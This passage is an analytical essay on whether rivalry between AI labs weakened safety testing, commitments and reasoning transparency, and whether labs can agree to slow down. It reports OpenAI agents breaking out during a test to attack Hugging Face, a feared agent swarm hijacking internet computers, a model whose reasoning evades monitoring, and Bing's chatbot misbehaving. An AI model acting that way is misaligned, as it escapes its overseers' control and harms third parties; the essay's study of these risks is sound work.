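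In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with its old rival Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. Mallaby thinks business schools will study the decision, since the two teams worked eight time zones apart and merging them might easily have produced chaos. He says the combined team overtook OpenAI in two and a half years.

Armstrong and colleagues had suggested merging projects to make a race safer, and Hassabis had once wanted the best scientists on one team so that nobody would need to hurry. Google, however, merged its two labs to compete better with OpenAI. The merger reduced the number of teams and ended a rivalry inside the company, but it also moved DeepMind, which had done Google's most theoretical research, towards building products.

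By December 2025, OpenAI and Google had switched positions. Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo sounding the alarm over Google's new model, Gemini 3, and Goldman (2025) compared the memo to the "code red" that Google had declared over ChatGPT three years earlier. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* likened the race by then to musical chairs because the lead had changed hands so often. The labs still reacted strongly to each other despite these changes.

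### How much competition changed

The best support for the race argument comes from Google. It had decided that a chatbot wasn't ready for the public, but released one within four months of a rival's launch. It may have fixed some faults in that time, since Pichai says the earlier version lacked some of its training. But Krawczyk's remarks suggest that the factual errors Raghavan later cited in court were still there in March 2023. Pichai later said of the years when Google was behind that "the Overton window shifted", meaning that the range of things the public would accept had changed.

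If the Justice Department is right that Google was protecting its search business, competition removed a commercial delay rather than a safety precaution. Yet a delay gives people time to find faults, whatever the reason for it. The theory also helps the case for a single lab in one respect, because a monopolist would have a selfish reason to go slowly unless it found a way to profit from going fast.

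Anthropic is a simpler case, because it said before any lawsuit that its decision depended on what others had released. But it had always intended to keep up with the leading labs, so its policy was to wait for a competitor to release first rather than for Claude to pass a safety test.

However, the harm in those first months was small compared with what DeepMind's founders feared. People got wrong answers, and a question-and-answer site for programmers temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because they so often looked right but were wrong. Altman warned users not to rely on it for facts. The public tolerated these errors much better than Google had expected, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within weeks. Google may still have been right about its own position. Google's shares were down 11% three months after ChatGPT's release, though investors were probably worried about more than Bard's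 mistake about a telescope.

None of these chatbots could have escaped human control, so their harmlessness is weak evidence that a similar rush would be safe with a much stronger AI. The rush also taught the labs that releasing a flawed model early could win an enormous audience with few consequences for the flaws, and that lesson could matter more. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". NASA's engineers learned a similar lesson each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings.

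### OpenAI's case for releasing early

Mallaby uses "gradualism" to mean being slow to release models. OpenAI has its own kind of gradualism, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases models early and often, and improves them using what users report. One argument for this is that no team of testers can think of everything that millions of people will try, so some faults will appear only after release, and it is better to find them while models are weak and mistakes do less harm. Another is that if a lab keeps its work private for years, the public and governments may have to deal with a very powerful AI all at once, with no experience of weaker ones.

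Bing's chatbot supports the first step of the argument. Microsoft had worked on it for months, but users found alarming behaviour within days of its release, and Microsoft could then limit that behaviour. An extra month of private testing might also have found it, but only if testers had held the kind of long, personal conversation that the reporter did.

ChatGPT also changed what informed people believed. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, told The Last Invention that it made him think human-level AI might be only a few years or a couple of decades away. He began to ask how anyone would control such machines and had no answer. He already had access to the field's research, but it took a working product to alarm him. The open letter asking labs to pause came four months after the launch. If OpenAI and Google had both kept their chatbots private, that debate would probably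 have started later, when more capable models had already been built.

This is a good argument for releasing weak models early, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to release one that November. An experiment meant to reveal faults would normally involve the safety staff, and would not reach ten times as many people as planned in its first five days. OpenAI may have believed in learning from users and still have chosen the date because of a rumour.

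The argument also assumes that early releases leave more time to prepare. ChatGPT attracted competitors and money, including a further $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023, and both made the next models arrive sooner. People became aware of the problem earlier but may have had less time to solve it. Amodei's figure of a few months is the only estimate from anyone involved of how much time waiting gained, and he was talking about one lab's delay.

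Users can report only the faults they notice, which limits what developers can learn from them, just as it limits market pressure. A chatbot professing love to a journalist is easy to notice, but when a fault is less visible, a model's makers might stop looking for it because millions of users are satisfied.

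## Whether labs have cut testing or loosened commitments because of rivals

Since 2023 the leading labs have published rules for testing their models and reports of the tests they ran. Outsiders can therefore compare a lab's promises with its conduct, which nobody could do for the chatbots of 2022. To show that competition eroded attention to safety, they have to establish both that a lab became less careful and that its rivals were the reason.

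The second step, showing that rivals caused the change, is much harder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the things that make every danger of AI worse. It separately lists corporate indifference, meaning that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake, and notes that AI often improves faster than experts expect, so precautions lag behind. Any of these could lead a lab to shorten a test or weaken a commitment, as could better testing software or an honest change of mind about how dangerous the models are.

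### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that the team checking it for catastrophic risks had squeezed the tests into a week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been long enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

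Both sides agree, then, that the team had to hurry. The role of rivals is inferred from the launch date. Google was due to open its annual developer conference the next day, and OpenAI presumably wanted to speak first. But organizations without close rivals also set launch dates and resist moving them, as NASA did with Challenger. GPT-4o was also the first major model that OpenAI tested under the safety framework it had published the previous December, so the week of testing was not a cut from any usual length.

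### From months to days

There is better evidence of a cut in testing from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. Eight people who tested its models, as employees or for outside organisations, said they had "just days" for work that would normally take "several months", according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had been given six months with GPT-4, and that one current tester called the new schedule reckless. METR also wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model that month in a relatively short time.

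People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the cause was competitive pressure from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's explanation was that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems thought it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework.

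The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change somewhat. The six-month figure is plausible, since OpenAI had a working GPT-4 for longer than that before releasing it. But GPT-4 was a big step up from earlier models, and its testers had to invent many of their tests. By 2025 OpenAI was releasing models far more often, each usually a smaller advance on the last, and it could reuse old tests. A lab that tested each model for six months would have a long queue of models waiting for release. Rivals are one reason labs release models so often, though.

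Automated tests can replace a lot of human labour when the testers know what they are looking for, but they help less with dangers nobody has thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is right, even an efficient test would have missed them if it lasted only days.

The shorter testing times are well supported by eight people's accounts and, in part, by OpenAI's own reply. The claim that competition caused them rests on anonymous insiders, who were in a position to know but had a grievance about the schedule. Their explanation and OpenAI's, which is that it automated tests, could both be true, because a lab that thinks its rivals are close behind has a strong reason to automate.

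### Safety reports that came late

A system card is a lab's report on a model's tests and known risks. Labs normally publish it with the model, but in 2025 some models came out before their system cards.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) pointed out that Google had told the US government in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant public releases. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, replied that this was an "experimental" release, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. She also said that Google was launching models more often to keep up with a fast-moving industry. That faster pace plausibly delayed the documentation,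 though Doshi did not say so.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. It said the model didn't need a separate card because it wasn't a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. The dispute is at least partly about definitions. A lab can have good reasons to label a model experimental or non-frontier, but by choosing the label it also decides when its own promise applies.

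When a report comes out late, outsiders lose the chance to object before millions of people are using the model. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor.

### Clauses about rivals

The labs' safety frameworks contain direct evidence that they expect competition to affect their standards, because several of them say what the lab may do if a rival is less careful:

- **OpenAI, April 2025.** If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.
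- **Google DeepMind, February 2025.** Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if every relevant developer had similar ones. Whether Google itself adopted them "may depend" on whether others did.
- **Anthropic, October 2024.** If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

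Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, had a much narrower exception. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A year later, the framework allowed Anthropic to loosen them in response to an ordinary competitor.

A serious argument supports these clauses. If one lab releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a second lab that refuses the same requests inconveniences its honest customers and barely slows down a terrorist, who will use the first lab's model. The argument is weaker for the danger that most worried DeepMind's founders, an AI that escapes control. If two labs each build an AI that might escape, the second AI adds its own risk, which the first lab's carelessness does not reduce.

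The clauses also make each lab's standard depend on the others'. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far it can lower its standard in one step, but a third lab could then cite OpenAI's lower standard as a reason to lower its own. The clauses permit labs to do this, but their existence is not evidence that any lab has used them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

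Anthropic went further when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old version as a commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, which it does not promise to follow alone.

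In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
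- **Safeguards too hard for one company.** For example, the research organisation RAND considered its highest standard of protection against the theft of a model "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Elsewhere, Anthropic tied the change in its policy more directly to competition. One of its executives told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections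 would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a lab itself citing competition as a reason for loosening a commitment. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that this explanation left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed the company had broken its word.

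However, Anthropic was responding to competition it expected. Its policy says that a situation in which a careful lab pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen", but looks likely enough to prepare for. The other reasons also matter, because a lab without competitors would have faced the same ambiguous tests and the same impossible security standard. Competition explains why Anthropic was unwilling to pause, since a lab without rivals would have lost time by pausing but not its position.

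The year before, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, predicted that companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very dangerous within a few years. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives her reason: they wouldn't have time to prepare the safeguards. A lab might run short of time even without pressure from rivals, although a race would bring dangerous AI sooner.

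Anthropic says the revision also strengthened its policy. The company must now publish risk reports on its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, send them to outside reviewers. It must also publish a plan with safety goals and grade its own progress, though it doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. Outsiders will therefore learn more about the risks, but Anthropic is less bound to stop because of them. It has kept some commitments that apply when it can be confident other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

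Even if Anthropic's reasoning is right, giving up the pledge has a drawback if a credible promise to go slowly makes rivals slow down too, as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Few companies had tried to make such a promise, and the next company that tries will find it harder to be believed.

### Google's promise about weapons

In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the change angered many engineers. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had made a ban on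 military use one of his two conditions for selling DeepMind in 2014.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

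The competition that Hassabis and Manyika described was between countries, so this case provides little evidence about a race between labs. A large government contract would tempt even a company with no rivals. Anthropic's refusal does show that a lab can turn down terms its main competitors have accepted, though Anthropic lost a major customer by doing so.

### Astra's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" lets people or other programs check whether a model is planning to deceive its users or cheat on a test. The check works only if the text reflects most of the model's actual reasoning.

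In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also disclosed that in tests of whether models could evade monitoring, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Deep View, OpenAI attributed this to Astra being smarter, which lets it solve a problem in fewer steps without writing down every thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the loss of monitorability "largely just a general consequence of increasing intelligence" and said the company was working on making its models write out more.

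Gizmodo relays another possible cause from The Information, which reported that OpenAI had partly developed Astra with a technique that makes AI more capable but can obscure its reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as "recurrent depth". In general terms, such a model runs a problem through the same internal layers several times before writing anything, so more of the work happens in numbers that nobody can read. Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. He had also co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report losses of interpretability (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*), as OpenAI did with Astra.

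Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised Astra in an essay titled *The case for reasoning transparency*. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), they saw a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning and argued that competitive pressure may weaken companies' motivation to improve it. They thought that regulation could help and that the industry could keep building more capable models as long as it designed them to stay transparent.

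OpenAI's own tests establish the decline, but Shah and Dragan's claim about its cause is an argument from incentives, though a reasonable one. Customers notice whether a model is quick and clever, but few care whether a safety researcher can follow its reasoning. But a monopolist would also like a cleverer model that costs less to run. If Shah and Dragan are right that designers can preserve transparency without giving up capability, OpenAI would have had a choice, though Pachocki's explanation might suggest that intelligence alone makes the loss unavoidable. It would then be worth knowing whether OpenAI chose as it did to save time.

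Shah and Dragan also work for one of OpenAI's main competitors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) says that articles on the platform where their essay appeared "should not be read as Google's official view", but Google's rivals may discount the essay anyway. Google's own models are a fair test of the argument, because Google is under at least as much competitive pressure as OpenAI. If their reasoning stays readable as they improve, competition can't be the whole explanation.

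OpenAI kept correcting Astra's system card after the release. It says it revised scores on a medical test and removed a comparison chart that had caused confusion, among other changes. Haste could have caused these errors, but careful organisations also make such errors and publish corrections.

### What staff have said

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six of the 13 signed anonymously, according to TIME. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and they asked for protection for employees who raised concerns. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. The signers complained about money and secrecy, which could also be problems at a profitable lab with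 no competitors, so the letter is better evidence that labs neglect safety than that competition makes them do it.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

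Robinson thinks careful people are falling short because they have no time, which is close to what the founders feared. In the passages Constantin quotes, Robinson doesn't say who or what OpenAI is sprinting from.

OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about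 the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. If their fear is justified, the damage is real regardless of OpenAI's motive, because a lab learns about many of its mistakes from employees who are willing to speak up. But the dispute is poor evidence about competition, because a company may guard its information for fear of lawsuits, hackers or embarrassment as well as rivals.

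The most direct testimony about rivals comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he says that safety policies gave way "in the name of competitive pressures". His examples are the pause pledge and Anthropic's reversal of a decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a lab doesn't keep its business customers' data. Presumably he counts the reversal as a safety matter because misuse is harder to spot without records.

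Zarkesh thinks the trouble starts with the sincere belief of Anthropic's leaders that the company will do more good than its competitors, not with greed. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and so to compromise on safety when caution might lose it the lead. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing AI towards improving itself as desirable. He also suspects that the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because its own speed would be harder to justify if they could be trusted.

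This closely resembles what Armstrong and colleagues called enmity, and Zarkesh adds a reason why it might persist even when the rivals improve. But his letter is one person's interpretation, and he left partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

A Google DeepMind engineer told Fortune that they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and that people push themselves hard "because it is a race". Google replied that the field was intensely competitive and that its researchers had publicly expressed excitement about their work. The engineer described exhaustion and did not mention skipped tests. Tired people make more mistakes, but Nolan's article gives no example of a resulting safety fault.

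### Whether haste contributed to the July break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Robinson cites OpenAI's failure to prevent this as a sign that the company takes too little care. Haste is a plausible cause, but he hasn't shown that it was one. OpenAI might have isolated the agents badly because its engineers were rushing, or it might have underestimated what the agents could do, a mistake that a lab with plenty of time could also make.

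Evidence about decisions made before the test would help explain the failure. If a manager had rejected a proposal for stronger isolation to protect a launch date, haste would be a good explanation, and if that date had depended on a competitor's launch, competition would be too. If nobody had imagined that the agents could get out, the failure would have more to do with a lack of foresight.

### When labs held back

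Labs have also given up speed for safety in some cases. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that after the incidents of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to make it safer. Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests. Despite his criticism, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Several labs have also let outside evaluators work inside them.

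Safety work had been growing before that. To meet the requirements of its own framework, Anthropic built programs that screen its models' inputs and outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on these safeguards in May 2025, and some other companies have since built similar screens for biological weapons. Anthropic says the cost to its business was reasonable, which may partly explain why competition didn't prevent the safeguards.

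These cases show that competition doesn't always make labs less careful. OpenAI was in a very close race when it shelved its launch. But most of the examples date from the months after a public scandal, when a lab had more to lose from another accident than from a short delay. The gains in safety are also hard to compare with the losses, because a lab could employ twice as many safety researchers as before and still be less safe if its models had become ten times as dangerous.

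Labs can delay releases for reasons other than caution. By August 2026 Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro while trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of its engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding. Google evidently didn't want to release a model that would compare badly with its rivals', so competition may have slowed the release.

### What data would settle the question

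Most of the evidence comes from people who left, people who spoke anonymously, and companies defending themselves. Labs already hold much better evidence in their own files. For each major model, it would help to know:

- when the final version was ready, when each safety test began and ended, and when managers set the launch date
- what the lab then knew or believed about its competitors' plans
- which tests the safety team wanted to run and didn't, and who made that decision
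- which faults came to light after release that a longer test would probably have found
- what share of the lab's staff and computing power went to safety, as well as the total.

Researchers could then compare launches by the same lab, some with a rival's model expected soon and some without, much as Hill and Stein compared protein projects led by the same scientist. If tests were shorter only when a rival was close, competition would be the likely cause. If tests had become shorter for every model, including minor ones that no competitor was trying to beat, OpenAI's explanation about automation would be more plausible. If more faults were found after the hurried launches, that would show that the lost testing time mattered. An evaluator with access to a lab's internal messages could do some of this work without publishing trade secrets.

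Even with dates and budgets, outsiders couldn't tell how safe the models were. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, and Cotra points out that companies don't make standard claims about risk that outsiders could check. Labs publish scores on tests of how well their models behave, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. A lab that cuts its testing from months to days may sincerely believe that safety hasn't suffered, and if it's wrong, outsiders currently have no reliable way to show it.

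## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

A lab that hurries only because its rivals do should welcome an agreement that slows all of them. Nobody has yet offered the leading labs a binding agreement, but they have had several weaker chances to show whether they would slow down, starting with a promise OpenAI made in 2018.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter of the principles it meant to follow. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

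OpenAI had much the same worry here as DeepMind's founders. Its remedy also resembled the singleton plan, since the best researchers would end up supporting one careful lab when the danger was greatest.

OpenAI has never announced that it was using the clause. It decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. DeepMind was the obvious candidate in 2018, but it might never have qualified, because Google owned it and OpenAI's founders had started their lab out of distrust of Google. OpenAI came closest to a merger in November 2023, just after its directors dismissed Altman. Reuters reported that they approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and combining OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei declined. But the directors were trying to fill a vacancy in a crisis, and there is no sign that they had the clause in mind.

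The clause also works badly when several labs are equally close to AGI. According to ifeng, Shane Legg still gives even odds of a "minimal AGI" by 2028, which is close to the charter's threshold. But his estimate covers the whole field. If three labs were equally likely to get there first, each would have about one chance in six, and OpenAI would have no reason to stop competing with any of them.

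Whether the promise is triggered also depends on what counts as AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman declared that the AGI era had begun. Legg replied that Astra didn't seem to meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. If Brockman is right, no rival can now reach AGI before OpenAI, so the promise has lapsed without anyone invoking it.

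OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to loosen its requirements in response to a careless competitor, whereas under its earlier charter it would help a competitor that was careful about safety.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the labs couldn't arrange it quickly. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

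No leading lab announced a pause. The letter didn't offer the labs an agreement to sign with each other, so a lab that stopped would have had no assurance that the rest would too. Google had just released Bard to catch up with OpenAI and had little wish to stop while it was behind. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked, but it hadn't agreed to keep doing so, and its rivals couldn't count on it.

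Amodei later added that he had rejected the idea partly because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

This is a reasonable point about research on the models themselves, but a weaker argument against preparing for a slowdown, because people can write laws, train inspectors and design ways to check a lab's computers without a dangerous model to study. Three years later, those preparations were still missing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI deliberately. They described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.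 They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools, but left open whether anyone should use them to slow down. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.

### What Amodei proposed in September 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 went further than the employees had. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He had changed his mind since earlier in the year, when he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and argued that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies agreed to slow down.

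Two things had changed Amodei's view. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

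His plan had three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading lab gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it is keeping its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

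Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The slowdown belonged to the second, which Amodei said required the whole industry.

He also stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. Labs would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Some news reports, including ifeng's, describe the plan as a slower release of new models. That isn't quite the same, because a lab could delay its releases and still use its unreleased models to build better ones, which is the process that alarmed Amodei.

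The essay doesn't specify the new speed, but Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. Gan's model suggests that gaining one year could require labs to give up most of their research on new capabilities. In the model, labs' computing power doubles every six months, and a lab that quadruples the computing power it puts into research only doubles its pace. If labs cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 25%, a dangerous period of 18 months would grow to just 22 months. By the same formula, they would have to cut the share to about 8% to gain a year, and to less than 2% to gain two. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how research responds to computing power.

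### Who agreed, and to what

Other labs replied quickly and warmly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply in full. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to give evaluators the same access. OpenAI had recently paused parts of its work on new models after the July attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

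Two of DeepMind's founders also favoured the proposal. Demis Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not run ahead of its safety. He thought the proposal was worth considering, though how to carry it out still needed serious discussion.

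The heads of rival labs had never before agreed so openly that they were moving too fast. But in these reports, Altman was the only one of the four to make a promise, and it concerned the evaluators, not the pace of development. Hassabis and Legg couldn't commit Google on their own, and DeepMind had new leadership by then.

President Trump rejected the idea. According to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), Trump said that pacing would hand China an advantage, and on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position.

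That is a little unfair to OpenAI. On 15 September, the day after Trump's attack, the company announced that it, Anthropic and Google wanted to set up a body to write standards for AI, as the Lithuanian news site 15min reported in *„OpenAI“, „Anthropic“ ir „Google“ nori sukurti DI standartų instituciją*. Such a body could write the common safety standards in Amodei's second step, but it wouldn't necessarily set the limits on speed. A standard written by three labs would bind the others only if they joined or a government adopted it.

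It is unclear whether the three have founded the body. In November, Amodei turned to Congress instead and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI in general. He wanted the law to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to Mowshowitz, and he didn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

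### What the White House Accord contains

Two weeks after dismissing the idea of pacing, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with six AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with both internal and external auditors for each company. It also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

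The Accord sets no penalties, as Gan points out, and a company could keep every promise in it and still speed up. But it could make a later slowdown easier, because it gives the main American labs a common list of checks and gets them used to outside auditors. It also helps that Meta and xAI signed it, since neither was among the three companies behind the standards body.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

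Any agreement on speed needs a way to measure it, and Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". An inspector can find a large data centre, but a lab can use the same chips to serve customers, test safety or train a stronger model. A lab that had agreed to cut its research could therefore cheat without buying or moving anything. Counting chips would also miss progress from better methods.

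Amodei's answer is to put evaluators inside the labs, much as supervisors work inside banks. Karpf objects to the comparison because the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs this with the threat of huge fines. He thinks evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill will be like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

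Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and top engineers can earn far more. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what a colleague at the lab does will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as much will be paid with money from the lab's own backers. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

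These are good reasons for a law, but voluntary evaluators can still be useful. An evaluator with no power to punish a lab can tell rivals that the lab has broken a deal. If those rivals then speed up again, the lab loses what it gained by cheating. For this to work, the evaluator must be free to report the breach, and the lab must not be able to end the evaluator's access first.

### Competition law

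American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or to delay better products, because customers would suffer. An agreement to slow down AI could look much like that. According to ABC News, Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government to consider waivers so that companies could set safety standards together.

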